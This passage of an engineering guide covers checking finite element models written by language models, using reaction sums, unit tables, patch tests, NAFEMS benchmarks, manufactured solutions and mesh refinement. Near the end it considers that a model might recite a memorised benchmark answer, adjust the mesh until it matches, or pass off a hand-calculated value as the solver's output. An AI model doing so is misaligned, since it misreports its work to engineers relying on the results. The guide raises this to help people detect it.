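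If there are fewer than six zero frequencies, something is restraining the model. A language model might have added a soft spring to get rid of a singularity warning. A vertical spring of 1 N/mm between the tip of the cantilever and the ground leaves five zero frequencies and raises the sixth to about 5 Hz. It carries only about 1 N of the 1,000 N load, so checking the deflection would not reveal it. The spring is harmless in this beam, but in a much more flexible part it could carry most of the load.

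The engineer then restores the supports and runs the frequency analysis again, which should now give no zero frequencies. If the support line mistakenly reads `ROOT, 2, 3` instead of `ROOT, 1, 3`, the root face can move along the beam. The model then has three zero frequencies, because the beam can slide out of the wall, swing up and down, and swing from side to side.

Counting the supports would not find this error. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model system for structural design that checks the supports before each run by looking for at least one fixed degree of freedom, meaning a direction in which a node can't move. The faulty root would pass this check because it has 16 of them, two at each of eight nodes.

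Prescribing a rigid movement is another way to find hidden connections. In Stockwell's procedure, the engineer holds one node in all six directions, removes every other support, and moves that node by one unit in each direction in turn. The rest of the model should follow without any stress. In a model made of bricks, the engineer has to control three nodes, because they can't prescribe a rotation at a single node. A linear analysis also needs the small-angle form of the rotation, in which each node moves at right angles to its radius. Moving every node to its true position after a one-degree turn would produce tens of MPa of false stress.

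The rotations can reveal errors that the translations don't. One example from Guerin and colleagues passes all three translations, but its strain energies in the rotations are 45 to 82, well above the limit of 0.01. This can happen when a spring connects two nodes that should coincide but don't. A translation moves both ends of the spring by the same amount, but a rotation moves them by different amounts and stretches the spring.

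When a language model writes the solver itself, a rigid translation can also expose errors in the elements. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* describes a solver, written by Claude Fable 5.1, that reproduced an exact solution for uniform deformation to within about 10⁻¹¹. GPT-6 Astra then tested it by moving the whole boundary by the same amount, and found that the interior node didn't move by that amount. The cause was a wrong derivative of a shape function. These derivatives must add up to zero within each element, or equal displacements at all the nodes would produce a strain.

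Passing is much weaker evidence. In the same study, GLM-5.2 accepted its own solver for three-dimensional vibration after checking rigid movements, the symmetry of the stiffness matrix and the geometry of a unit cube, but the solver then failed on a mesh of distorted elements. Tripling every stiffness in a model would not change the result of a rigid-movement test, because that result is zero, so F1, F2 and F6 pass the test.

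### Supports that hold too much

Extra supports don't produce zero frequencies or warnings, and sometimes they don't change the results of the intended analysis. Suppose the language model also fixes the two mid-height nodes of the cantilever's end face in the x direction. In bending, the top of the beam stretches and the bottom shortens, while the material at mid-height stays the same length. These nodes would not have moved along the beam anyway, so the deflection, stress and reactions are correct.

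Heating the model reveals the extra support. The engineer adds an expansion coefficient to a copy of the file, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per kelvin for steel, and raises the temperature by 100 K everywhere. The first run uses just enough support to stop rigid movement: one corner node fixed in x, y and z, a second one further along the beam fixed in y and z, and a third across the width fixed in z. The beam should grow by

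```
α·L·ΔT = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ × 500 mm × 100 K = 0.6 mm
```

and have no stress. Any stress comes from inside the model, for example from a rigid connection that doesn't expand with the steel. In an assembly, the engineer first gives every part the same material, because different materials would cause real stresses.

A second run uses the supports in the file. The rigid wall stops the root from widening, so a few hundred MPa of stress near the wall is correct. That stress should fade within about one beam depth, and the tip should still move by about 0.6 mm. With the extra support at the tip, the beam can't lengthen freely, and the compression along it approaches E·α·ΔT, or 252 MPa.

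Published procedures give limits for most of these tests. The table includes NASA's current standard for spacecraft loads (2026) and an older NASA recommended practice, *Flight Loads Analysis as a Spacecraft Design Tool* (1996).

| Test | ECSS | NASA (2026) | NASA (1996) | Guerin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rigid-body frequency | 0.005 Hz | 0.0001 Hz | Generally 0.001 Hz | 0.005 Hz |
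| Same, as a fraction of the first flexible frequency | 1/10,000 | No limit | 1/100 | 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 |
| Strain energy in a rigid movement | 0.001 J | Negligible or zero | No limit | About 0.1 |
| Leftover force and moment | 0.1 N and 1.5 N·m | No limit | Zero | 1 N and 0.5 N·m |
| Free thermal expansion | 0.01 MPa at 100 K | No limit | Negligible forces | Zero stress |

The ECSS values are typical, and the supplier and customer can change them. The frequency limits differ by a factor of 50, but this rarely matters for finding setup faults. The soft spring, at 5 Hz, fails all of them. The units matter more, because the ECSS limit on strain energy is for a movement of 1 m or 1 radian. In a model in millimetres, a movement of one unit is 1 mm, so the energy limit for a translation has to be a million times smaller.

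### Mass, weight and units

The tip load doesn't depend on the density, so F7 passes every static test so far. A run under gravity alone exposes it. The step for the reference cantilever needs these lines:

```
*DLOAD
BEAM, GRAV, 9810., 0., 0., -1.
```

The beam has a volume of 500,000 mm³ and a mass of 3.93 kg, so the wall should carry about 38.5 N. With F7, the wall carries 38,500 N. CalculiX prints about 37.9 N for the correct ten-element model, because the force it prints for a supported node includes any load on that node, and the root nodes carry 0.6 N of the weight. Guerin and colleagues apply gravity along x, y and z in turn. The run along x would also reveal the extra support at the tip, which would take about half the weight.

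F7 can look correct when the engineer checks the total mass or the weight. If the solver or preprocessor prints the total mass, the faulty model gives 3.925, which looks like the expected 3.93 kg. But the unit of mass in this file is the tonne, so the correct value is 0.003925. If the language model also writes gravity as 9.81 instead of 9810, the two errors cancel and the weight comes out at the correct 38.5 N, but the frequencies are still wrong by a factor of about 32. The engineer should therefore write down the expected mass in the file's own units and check the value of gravity separately.

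Every consistent set of units must satisfy force = mass × acceleration, which is why the unit of mass here is the tonne. Ansys' *Definition of a consistent system of units (required for LS-DYNA)* lists several such sets, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Consistent Units* explains how to derive one from three base units, usually length, mass and time. The inch-based system starts from length, force and time instead, so its unit of mass is awkward.

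| Length, mass, time | Force | Stress | Density of steel | Modulus of steel | Gravity | Mass of the reference beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m, kg, s | N | Pa | 7,850 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 9.81 | 3.925 |
| mm, tonne, s | N | MPa | 7.85 × 10⁻⁹ | 210,000 | 9,810 | 0.003925 |
| mm, kg, ms | kN | GPa | 7.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 210 | 0.00981 | 3.925 |
| mm, g, ms | N | MPa | 0.00785 | 210,000 | 0.00981 | 3,925 |
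| inch, lbf·s²/inch, s | lbf | psi | 7.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.05 × 10⁷ | 386 | 0.0224 |

Engineers should test any table of units before relying on it, even one from a solver's maker. The table by viniciusgomes includes a system with millimetres, kilograms, newtons and seconds. This system is inconsistent, because one kilogram times 1 mm/s² is 0.001 N, and anyone who follows it will enter the density of steel as 7.85 × 10⁻⁶ kg/mm³, which is F7. Altair's units table for Radioss, another of its solvers, gives the yield stress of steel as 206 MPa in one row and as 2.06 × 10⁵ Pa in another, which is a thousand times less.

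The inch and pound system in the article by viniciusgomes is also internally inconsistent, by a factor of 386. Nastran users often enter densities in pounds anyway and add a parameter, WTMASS, that multiplies them by 0.00259, or 1/386. If a language model copies the density from such a file but leaves out the parameter, the part will be 386 times too heavy.

Checking the total mass can't reveal F1, because turning the section on its side doesn't change the volume. ECSS also requires a check of the centre of gravity and the moments of inertia, which measure how hard it is to spin the body about each axis. In F1 the moments of inertia about the y and z axes are swapped. They differ by only 0.8 per cent in a beam this slender, so the engineer would have to compare them to at least three digits to notice. F2 has no effect on mass, weight or inertia.

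### Changing the load

In a linear model, doubling the load should double every displacement, stress and reaction. If it doesn't, the file contains contact, plasticity, large displacements or a second load that stayed the same. Setting the specified load to zero directly tests for that second load, because all the results should then be zero. If the language model added gravity without being asked, the tip of the cantilever would still sink by 0.014 mm.

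Reversing the load on a linear model should reverse the sign of every result. This test is most useful for parts that only rest on a surface. A real part would lift off when the load pulls it upwards, so if the results only change sign, the model has wrongly attached the part to the surface. All eight faulty cantilevers pass both tests because their response is still proportional to the load.

Checking symmetry also requires no formula. The cantilever and its load are the same on both sides of a vertical plane along the middle, so the stresses on the two sides should match and the middle should not move sideways. F5 and the load on one side edge both fail this check. Errors that affect both sides equally, including the other seven faults, pass it.

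The engineer should also plot the loads and supports on the geometry. Luo and colleagues' system draws the structure with its dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for the user's approval before starting the solver. They designed this step to catch misreadings such as a load in the wrong direction or a span confused with the total length. In such a picture of the cantilever, F1, F4 and F5 are easy to see. F3 is visible only if each arrow has its value beside it, and F2 and F7 don't appear.

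### Heat in and heat out

In a steady heat problem, the heat that enters the model plus the heat generated inside it must equal the heat that leaves. The brick and insulation wall has a predicted heat flow of 6.8 W/m², so that much should enter on the warm side and leave on the cold side. The engineer should add up the heat flows at the nodes instead of integrating the plotted heat flux. Like stresses, the plotted values are calculated from derivatives of the solution, so they may not balance on a coarse mesh.

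The total also has to match the specification. If a 50 W heater fills a block of 0.002 m³ and the solver expects watts per cubic metre, the correct entry is 25,000. If the language model enters 50 instead, the heater produces only 0.1 W, and the heat flows still balance because 0.1 W also leaves. This error is the thermal counterpart of F3. The counterpart of F2 is a wrong conductivity, which changes the heat flow through the wall but not the balance.

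Listing the heat flow for each surface helps find missing boundary conditions. If the file omits the cooling on one wall of a furnace, the heat leaves through the other walls and the total still balances, but the flow through that wall is zero.

In a thermal test similar to the rigid movement test, the engineer removes all heat sources and sets every prescribed temperature, including that of the surrounding air, to 20 °C. The whole model should settle at 20 °C with no heat flow. A leftover source would warm it, and an air temperature of 293 in a file that otherwise uses degrees Celsius would be obvious.

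If the temperatures change with time, the material stores the difference between the heat entering and leaving, and this depends on its density and specific heat. The 200 mm of brick in the wall stores about 290 kJ per square metre for each degree of warming. If its average temperature rises by 10 degrees, about 2.9 MJ more heat must have entered each square metre than left it. A brick density 1,000 times too high would raise this to 2,900 MJ but leave the steady heat flow at 6.8 W/m².

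## Running the setup on cases with known answers

Reaction sums and heat balances come out the same whether a beam is steel or rubber and whether its elements are good or poor. An engineer can also test the stiffness and the elements by running the setup on a known case, which is a problem whose answer comes from theory or a published benchmark.

Passing a known case does not show that other files from the same setup are correct. Suppose a language model writes a file for a thick steel pipe under pressure and the solver returns the textbook stress. This shows that the solver works, the element can represent this kind of stress, and the material and pressure lines in that file are right. The engineer's own bracket needs a separate file, and the load in it may still be five times too large. Upadhyay and Reinhart make the same distinction about their FEniCS system. They measured the language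 model's part separately because the system's ten known cases test the solver templates, which people wrote.

### Turning the real file into a known case

It is more informative to alter the real file until it describes a problem with a known answer, and to leave every other line alone. Take the reference cantilever with a 20 mm hole drilled through its width, at mid-height and halfway along. No simple formula gives the stress at the hole under the tip load, but these altered versions all have known answers:

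| Version | Known answer | Left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Hole filled | Tip deflection 0.96 mm; 48 MPa at 100 mm from the wall | Support, load, material, element type |
| Load turned into a pull along the beam | Peak stress of about 3.7 MPa at the hole | Hole, mesh, support, size of the load |
| Hole filled, pull along the beam, Poisson's ratio zero | 1 MPa everywhere; beam lengthens by 0.00238 mm | Support, modulus, element type, size of the load |

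When pulled, the drilled beam acts as a 50 mm wide plate with a central hole, so the stress concentration formula from the hand calculations applies. The factor is 2.23 and the average stress beside the hole is 1.67 MPa, so the peak stress is 3.7 MPa. Setting Poisson's ratio to zero stops the steel from thinning as it stretches, so the rigid wall no longer disturbs the stress near it. The answer is then exact on any mesh, so even a small deviation needs an explanation.

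The original cantilever file would show such a deviation. It puts an equal force on each of the eight nodes of the end face, which is not the same as a uniform load. According to *A Proposed Standard Set of Problems to Test Finite Element Accuracy* (MacNeal and Harder, 1985), the right way to spread an end load depends on the element. For a 20-node brick, a uniform pull of 1,000 N needs 333 N on each mid-side node and −83 N on each corner. With 125 N on every node, the total is right but the stress near the tip is uneven. This is harmless in the cantilever, where the important stress is at the other end, but it would matter in a lug that is most likely to break beside the load.

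Each line of the real file should appear unchanged in at least one of the altered versions, because changing a line can remove a fault in it. If the original load mistakenly acts sideways (F5), replacing it with a pull removes the mistake, so only the version with the filled hole can reveal it. Some faults don't show up in any of the three versions. For example, if the file places the hole 150 mm from the wall instead of 250 mm, the versions without a hole don't contain the error, and under a pull the peak stress is the same at either position. Under the real load, the bending stress around the misplaced hole would be 40 per cent higher. The engineer has to find this error by comparing the file with the drawing.

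If a language model makes the alterations, a text-comparison program will show whether it also changed any other line.

### Patch tests and awkward elements

The patch test checks whether elements of irregular shape can reproduce a uniform stress. MacNeal and Harder's version for flat plates is a rectangle of 0.24 by 0.12 with four inner nodes at uneven positions, so that none of the elements is rectangular. Young's modulus is 10⁶ and Poisson's ratio is 0.25, in any consistent units. The engineer prescribes these displacements on the outer edge and leaves the inner nodes free:

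```
u = 10⁻³·(x + y/2)
v = 10⁻³·(y + x/2)

strains:        10⁻³ in x, in y and in shear
direct stress:  E·10⁻³/(1 − ν)     = 1,333 in x and in y
shear stress:   E·10⁻³/(2(1 + ν))  = 400
```

Every element should return these stresses. If it does, results for any problem will approach the right answer as the mesh gets finer, although MacNeal and Harder warn that convergence may be too slow to be useful. For example, the linear bricks of F6 pass the patch test, yet one layer of them makes the cantilever about a third too stiff.

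Some widely used elements fail the patch test. Abaqus' *Patch test for plate bending* reports exact results for nine of ten shell elements. The tenth, S8R, is a quadratic shell that passes only when the elements are rhombic. An automatic mesher rarely produces rhombic elements on a complicated part, so a language model that picks S8R because quadratic elements are usually more accurate could make the results worse.

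The makers of commercial solvers have already run these tests, so an engineer can look up the result for the element used in the file. A solver written by a language model has no such record. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for finite element code written by language models, argues that patch tests and similar checks are especially valuable for such code because their failures are easy to interpret.

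MacNeal and Harder added harder problems because easy ones can hide an element's weaknesses. Two early Nastran plate elements, one designed by MacNeal, had been tested by their developers only on a rectangular plate under a sideways load. Later verification problems didn't reveal the elements' weaknesses either, because the people who chose them wanted good agreement with theory. The 1985 set therefore includes a slender cantilever meshed with rectangles, then trapezoids, then parallelograms. Under a unit load in its own plane, the tip should move 0.1081 with each mesh. The elements all have equal volume, so any difference comes from their shape. Other problems use a twisted beam, a curved roof and a hemisphere.

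An engineer should pick a known case that is difficult in the same way as the real model. For a thin curved shell, the test case should also be curved. For a rubber seal, it should use a Poisson's ratio close to 0.5, where many element types become far too stiff.

### A pipe under pressure

The thick-walled cylinder is a convenient known case because its formulas hold for any dimensions. Take a steel pipe with an inner radius a of 50 mm, an outer radius b of 100 mm and a pressure p of 60 MPa inside. The hoop stress acts around the circumference, and the radial stress acts outwards from the axis:

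```
hoop stress at the inner surface = p·(b² + a²)/(b² − a²) = 100 MPa
hoop stress at the outer surface = 2·p·a²/(b² − a²)      = 40 MPa
radial stress                    = −60 MPa inside, 0 outside
```

These stresses don't depend on the material or on what happens at the ends of the pipe. The axial stress and the movement of the inner surface do:

| Ends of the pipe | Axial stress (MPa) | Outward movement of the inner surface (mm) |
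|---|---|---|
| Held so that the pipe can't change length | 12 | 0.0272 |
| Free | 0 | 0.0281 |
| Closed by caps that the pressure pushes on | 20 | 0.0267 |

A request for "a pipe under 60 MPa of internal pressure" does not specify whether the ends are open, capped or fixed axially. A check of the hoop stress alone would pass all three cases, but the axial stress shows which one the language model chose.

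The mesh has to be fine enough for this comparison, because a coarse mesh can give the wrong stress even when the setup is correct. This happened in Upadhyay and Reinhart's tests on a cylinder like this one and on a plate with a hole. The cylinder's maximum combined stress was 16 per cent off with 106 elements and less than 1 per cent off beyond about 14,000. The stress in the plate should have reached 300 MPa, but it reached only 188 MPa with 164 elements. With about 6,000 elements, it reached 300 MPa.

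### Published benchmarks and verification manuals

NAFEMS publishes benchmarks for shapes that have no simple formula, and most solver makers report how their programs perform on them. LE1 is a flat plate with an elliptical outline and an elliptical hole, pulled outwards by 10 MPa on its outer edge. Abaqus' *LE1* gives a target of 92.7 MPa for the stress along the edge of the hole at point D. The table shows the results that correct Abaqus files produce.

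| Element | Coarse mesh (MPa) | Fine mesh (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear triangle (CPS3) | 51.04 | 71.26 |
| Linear quadrilateral, reduced integration (CPS4R) | 40.48 | 56.18 |
| Linear quadrilateral (CPS4) | 66.73 | 84.54 |
| Quadratic triangle (CPS6) | 89.10 | 94.01 |
| Quadratic quadrilateral (CPS8) | 84.54 | 92.81 |

An engineer who gets 67 MPa from a coarse mesh of CPS4 elements has therefore reproduced the benchmark, even though the result is 28 per cent below the target. The published value for the same element and mesh is a better check on a run than the target, because the engineer can require a match to several digits, and a setup fault is then much less likely to go unnoticed.

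LE10 is a thick elliptical plate with a pressure of 1 MPa on its upper face, and the target is a compressive stress of 5.38 MPa at point D. SimScale's *thick plate under pressure* notes that this target is a numerical result. It seems to be accurate, since Seamplex's *NAFEMS LE10 thick plate pressure benchmark* gets −5.36 MPa with 106 elements, −5.41 with 7,330 and −5.38 with 53,260, all from the same input file. Altair's *OS-V* reports a wider range, from 4.91 to 5.94 MPa in magnitude over six meshes. With brick and wedge elements, its finer mesh was further from the target than its coarse one. A tolerance of 10 per cent would reject the 5.94 MPa result, so missing a benchmark target doesn't prove that a model has a fault.

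Verification manuals contain many more cases. The Ansys manual has test cases numbered up to 324, including a thick-walled cylinder (VM38) and a plate with a hole (VM142), followed by a selection of NAFEMS problems, and the input files are available. An engineer can take the supplied file closest to the real analysis, confirm that it gives the printed result, and then replace its element type, material lines and load keyword with those from the generated file.

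The manuals also contain mistakes. Abaqus' *LE6* describes a skew plate under a pressure of 7.0 kPa with a target stress of 0.802 MPa. In the forum thread *LE6 Skew plate under normal pressure*, a user asked for help because their result was off by a factor of ten. Another user noticed that the Abaqus input files contain 0.7 kPa, and later reported that the maker had corrected the manual for the 2025 version. SOLIDWORKS's *Skew Plate under Normal Pressure* also gives 0.7 kPa, with the same target. An agent told to reach 0.802 MPa from the misprinted LE6 would have to add an error to a correct file. Ansys' *VMFEBSTA-LE1 Linear Elastic Analysis on an Elliptical Membrane* reports a good result of 93.026 MPa for LE1 but places it at point C, which is on the outer edge according to its own list of dimensions. It helps to confirm a target in two places before blaming the setup.

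### Choosing the answer first

Many problems with changing materials or several kinds of physics have no exact solution and no benchmark. For these, the analyst can use the method of manufactured solutions. *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) describes the steps. The analyst chooses a smooth field, which doesn't have to solve the real problem, and substitutes it into the governing equation. The remainder becomes an extra source term. The chosen field solves the modified equation exactly, so the analyst can calculate the error of a run at every point and check that it shrinks at the rate theory predicts.

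A steel bar 1 m long with a conductivity k of 50 W/(m·K) is enough to show this. The engineer chooses the temperature T = 100 − 80x², in °C with x in metres, and derives everything else from it:

```
equation:    −k·T″ = q
derivatives: T′ = −160x,  T″ = −160
source:      q = 50 × 160 = 8,000 W/m³
left end:    T(0) = 100 °C
right end:   −k·T′(1) = 8,000 W/m² leaving the bar
```

The engineer enters the source and the two end conditions and runs the model with linear elements. In this simple problem the temperatures at the nodes are exact. The error between nodes is largest in the middle of each element, where it equals 20h² for elements of length h. The table also shows two setup faults.

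| Elements | Largest error, correct file (K) | Conductivity entered as 25 (K) | Outflow at the right end missing (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 80 | 160 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 80 | 160 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 80 | 160 |

Halving the element size divides the error of the correct file by four, as expected with linear elements. The error of the faulty files stays the same however fine the mesh is. An engineer who checked only one mesh could mistake a small fault for discretisation error, but the rate at which the error falls as the mesh is refined distinguishes the two.

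What the test can detect depends on the field. Quadratic elements reproduce 100 − 80x² exactly, so measuring their convergence rate requires a field they can't reproduce exactly, such as a sine wave. A field that doesn't change with time doesn't test the density or specific heat.

Manufactured solutions also replace the real loads and boundary conditions, so they can't show whether those are right. They are most useful where the language model chooses the terms of the equations, as in MOOSE or FEniCS. For a bracket in CalculiX, an engineer usually learns more from simplified versions of the real file. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) uses manufactured solutions to audit a collection of solver programs before they become training data for a language model, because most of the problems have no exact solution to compare with.

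### How agents do on known cases

In the tests of their Abaqus agent, Lei and colleagues counted a run as passed if its result was within 10 per cent of the reference. The table gives the errors in all 18 runs, 16 of which passed.

| Problem | Quantity | Error in each run |
|---|---|---|
| LE1 | Stress at the edge of the elliptical hole | −5.1%, no result, +2.1% |
| LE3 | Displacement of a hemispherical shell | +0.7%, +0.4%, +0.4% |
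| T1 | Stress beside a hot spot in a plate | −0.8%, −0.8%, −198% |
| L-bracket | Buckling load | +4.1%, +4.1%, +3.7% |
| Tapered cantilever | Stress under its own weight | +7.1%, +7.0%, +7.8% |
| Deep beam | Lowest natural frequency | −0.03%, −0.04%, −0.03% |

The error of −198 per cent came from a wrong sign. Abaqus' *T1* gives the target as 50 MPa, so the agent must have reported about −49 MPa. Lei and colleagues trace this to a sign flip in the extracted stress, which passed the agent's own checks and the review. They don't say how the flip happened. In a large plate, the radial stress just outside a hot spot is −50 MPa where the hoop stress is +50 MPa, so the agent may have read the wrong component. An engineer could have predicted the sign without a formula, because the hot spot expands and stretches the ring of cold metal around it, which makes the hoop stress tensile.

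The failed LE1 run had a unit mismatch between two modelling steps. The mismatch became apparent only when the agent extracted the result, and the attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without an answer. This is better for the engineer than a wrong answer that could be mistaken for a valid result.

Lei and colleagues write that sound models fall well inside the 10 per cent window and real errors fall far outside it. The tapered cantilever doesn't quite fit this pattern, because all three runs were 7 to 8 per cent too high. A deviation this consistent has a systematic cause, perhaps the mesh or the reference value, but a small setup fault would produce the same result.

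The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which stood in for the engineer. This reviewer asked for corrections in 27 of 134 reviews. The corrections were all about the intended problem, such as the direction of a load or the shape shown in a figure. Without them, fewer than 16 of the 18 runs would probably have passed.

*MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used manufactured solutions to test the MOOSE assistant of the same name. The assistant ran on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The ten problems covered diffusion, heat conduction, porous flow, elasticity, fluid flow and two others, all on a unit square. Eight of the assistant's input files ran and met the accuracy limit.

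Both failures ended in an error message. In one, the square was insulated on all sides, so adding any constant to a solution gives another solution. The request therefore specified the average value, but the agent set up this condition incorrectly and the solver stopped after 50 iterations. In the other, the agent entered the name of a function where MOOSE requires a number.

The accuracy limit was loose. It allowed a root-mean-square error of 0.1 over the square, where the chosen field in the steady diffusion problem has a root mean square of only 0.5. A diffusivity of 1.2 instead of 1 would give an error of 0.083 and pass. The actual error was 0.00016, which rules out a fault of that kind. The errors for one time-dependent diffusion problem (0.023) and for the growth of material phases (0.017) are harder to interpret because they are over 100 times larger. Long time steps or a small mistake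 in the file could explain them. Li and colleagues ran each problem on only one mesh, and they plan to add refinement.

Every file that ran also passed, whereas about half of the runnable files in MooseBench were faulty. Much of the difference is probably due to the requests, because Li and colleagues supplied the equation, the source terms and all the boundary conditions, and the agent only had to translate them into MOOSE's format. Language models may be better at translating a fully specified problem than at working out the specification. But the agent could also look up documentation and repair its files, and ten problems are too few to separate these effects.

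### Answers the language model may already know

A language model may have seen a famous benchmark and its answer during training. The Seamplex page on LE10 prints a complete input file next to the target, and CoFEA has put files for CalculiX, Code_Aster and Elmer on GitHub. A model that has learned the answer could report it without a sound run. It could also keep changing the mesh until it gets that number, which is feasible on LE1 because correct files produce anything from 40 to 94 MPa. If it copies a published file, the result is genuine but is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unpublished part. Li and colleagues let their agent read the published reference file for a reactor duct, so they describe the exercise as a demonstration of the workflow, not a test of independent modelling.

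There is good evidence of memorisation in general. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched web text for benchmark questions, and most of those it found appeared with their answers. *Hubble* (2025) planted test questions in training data, and accuracy on one test set rose for questions repeated more than 16 times. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered mathematics problems so that they needed harder methods, and found subtler kinds of memorisation than word-for-word recall.

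There is little evidence for engineering problems. *EngiBench* (2025) made small changes to the wording or numbers of such problems, and average accuracy fell only from 82.9 to 81.5 per cent. That suggests memorisation has a small effect on ordinary exercises, but the effect could be larger for a benchmark that dozens of manuals repeat. Nobody appears to have tested whether language models know the NAFEMS answers. Lei and colleagues withheld the reference values from their reviewer but didn't check whether the agent's model had memorised them. Their results are weak evidence that the agent wasn't simply reciting answers, since it would then have given +50 MPa for T1 and would not have produced a value 7 per cent too high for the tapered cantilever three times.

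The engineer can change the case so that a memorised answer is no longer correct. LE1 is linear, so reducing the pressure from 10 to 7.3 MPa lowers the target stress to 67.7 MPa, while scaling every length by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The pipe formulas allow more variation, because the engineer can pick any two radii. A language model could still scale the old answer or calculate a new one from the formula and present it as the solver's result, so the engineer should leave the expected value out of the request and read the stress from the solver's own results file.

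## Refining the mesh and estimating the error that remains

Published solutions show how accurate an element is on the problems they cover. Engineers have to estimate the discretisation error for the part they are analysing from their own model. They run the model on several meshes and estimate the remaining error from how the result changes.

"Convergence" has two meanings here. A run converges when the solver's iterations settle on an answer for the given mesh, and several agent benchmarks counted this as success. Mesh convergence means that a result approaches a fixed value as the elements get smaller. The cantilever with ten linear bricks (F6) solves without trouble, but its computed deflection is a third too small.

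### Three meshes and an error band

The engineer first chooses a quantity that the specification requires, to compare across meshes. Stresses need finer meshes than displacements because, with linear elements, halving the element size typically divides the error in a displacement by four but the error in a stress only by two. The stress at a fixed point, such as the top of the cantilever 100 mm from the wall, is a better choice than the highest stress anywhere in the model, whose location can move from one mesh to the next.

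The engineer then runs at least three meshes, shrinking the elements by the same ratio r in every direction and keeping the element type and total load unchanged. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial for fluid dynamics, suggests making the finest mesh first and removing every other grid line to get the coarser ones. It sets a minimum ratio of 1.1, because other numerical errors can hide the effect of a smaller change in element size. Automatic meshers rarely produce an exact ratio, but the engineer can calculate an effective one from the element counts. If a solid model grows from 40,000 to 135,000 elements, r is the cube root of 135/40, or 1.5.

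Richardson extrapolation assumes that the error shrinks as a power p of the element size h, and uses three results to find the limit. With f1 for the fine mesh, f2 for the medium one and f3 for the coarse one, the formulas are:

```
assumption:             f(h) = f0 + A·h^p
observed order:         p    = ln[(f2 − f3)/(f1 − f2)] / ln r
extrapolated value:     f0   ≈ f1 + (f1 − f2)/(r^p − 1)
grid convergence index: GCI  = Fs·|(f1 − f2)/f1| / (r^p − 1)
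```

If r and p are both 2, each halving of the element size divides the error by four. The last refinement therefore removed three quarters of the medium mesh's error, and the error left on the fine mesh is a third of the change in the result between the two meshes.

Roache proposed the grid convergence index in *Perspective* as a uniform way to report mesh refinement studies in fluid dynamics. The index multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor Fs to give a percentage band around the fine-mesh result. In *On the quantification of discretization uncertainty* (2021), Bect, Zio and colleagues applied it to a finite element cantilever. They point out that the band is centred on the fine-mesh value, not the extrapolated one, and doesn't correspond to any stated probability.

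Sources disagree about the safety factor. The NPARC tutorial uses 3 for two meshes and 1.25 for three or more. Bect and colleagues report that Roache is stricter, recommending 3 in general and 1.25 only if theory gives the order in advance and the engineer has checked that the results follow it. *Error Analysis of a Model Order Reduction Framework for Financial Risk Analysis* (2021) turns this into a rule that allows 1.25 with three meshes if the observed order is within 10 per cent of the theoretical one. This rule seems sensible for a generated model, since nobody has experience with its mesh.

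The formulas are accurate only in the asymptotic range (Phillips and Roy, 2014), where the meshes are fine enough for the error to follow the power law. A first check is the ratio of the last change to the one before it, R = (f1 − f2)/(f2 − f3). *Flow Characteristics of Elastically Mounted Slit Cylinder at Sub-critical Reynolds Number* (2022) treats a value between 0 and 1 as steady convergence and a negative value as oscillation. If R is above 1, the changes are growing and there is no limit to extrapolate to.

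The NPARC tutorial also includes a check for the asymptotic range, but if p is calculated from the same three results, the check shows only that the two finest results are close together. It divides the index for the two coarser meshes by r^p times the index for the two finer ones. The tutorial treats a ratio close to 1 as proof of the asymptotic range, as does *An Improved Finite Element Modeling Method for Triply Periodic Minimal Surface Structures* (2025). But when p comes from those three results, the ratio simplifies to f1/f2. In the tutorial's example, this is 0.97050/0.96854, or 1.002. Comparing p with the theoretical order is a real test, and so is adding a fourth mesh.

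### Why one layer of linear elements is too stiff

A flat version of the linear brick is enough to explain F6. It has four corners, length a and height b, carries stress only in its own plane, and has its centre at x = y = 0. When a piece of a real beam bends to a curvature κ, its top and bottom edges become arcs. The steel also thins slightly where it stretches and thickens where it shortens. The element's edges have to stay straight, so it can only tilt its two ends towards each other. Its strains are then:

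```
along the beam:  κ·y   (correct)
vertical:        0     (should be −ν·κ·y)
shear:           κ·x   (should be 0)
```

A fully integrated element includes the energy of all these strains. Dividing that energy by the energy of a real beam with the same curvature gives the excess stiffness:

```
1/(1 − ν²) + (a/b)²/(2(1 + ν))  =  (1/(1 + ν))·[1/(1 − ν) + ½(a/b)²]
```

For a square steel element the first term is 1.10 and the second, from the false shear, is 0.38, so the element is 1.48 times as stiff as it should be. Engineers call this shear locking. The second term grows with the square of the element's length, so with five elements, each 100 mm long, instead of ten, the ratio would be 2.64 and the tip would move only 0.36 mm. F4, the spread load, gives the same deflection, so you can't tell from a single run whether the mesh is poor or the load is wrong.

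With n layers of square elements, only the bending of each layer about its own middle is too stiff. This part makes up 1/n² of the section's stiffness, so the beam is too stiff by a factor of 1 + 0.4835/n². Dividing the bending deflection of 0.9524 mm by this factor gives the estimates in the table. They leave out the 0.007 mm of shear deflection and the variation of the bending moment within each element, so a solver would give slightly different values.

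| Layers | Elements | Element size (mm) | Stiffness relative to the real beam | Estimated deflection (mm) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 1.484 | 0.6420 | −33% |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 1.121 | 0.8497 | −11% |
| 4 | 160 | 12.5 | 1.030 | 0.9244 | −2.9% |
| 8 | 640 | 6.25 | 1.008 | 0.9452 | −0.8% |

The last three rows give:

```
R   = (0.9452 − 0.9244)/(0.9244 − 0.8497)     = 0.278
p   = ln(1/0.278)/ln 2                        = 1.85
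f0  = 0.9452 + 0.0208/(2^1.85 − 1)            = 0.953 mm
GCI = 1.25 × (0.0208/0.9452)/(2^1.85 − 1)     = 1.1%
```

The observed order is within 10 per cent of the theoretical value of 2, so a safety factor of 1.25 is acceptable. The engineer would report 0.945 mm with an error band from 0.935 to 0.955 mm, which contains the correct value of 0.952 mm.

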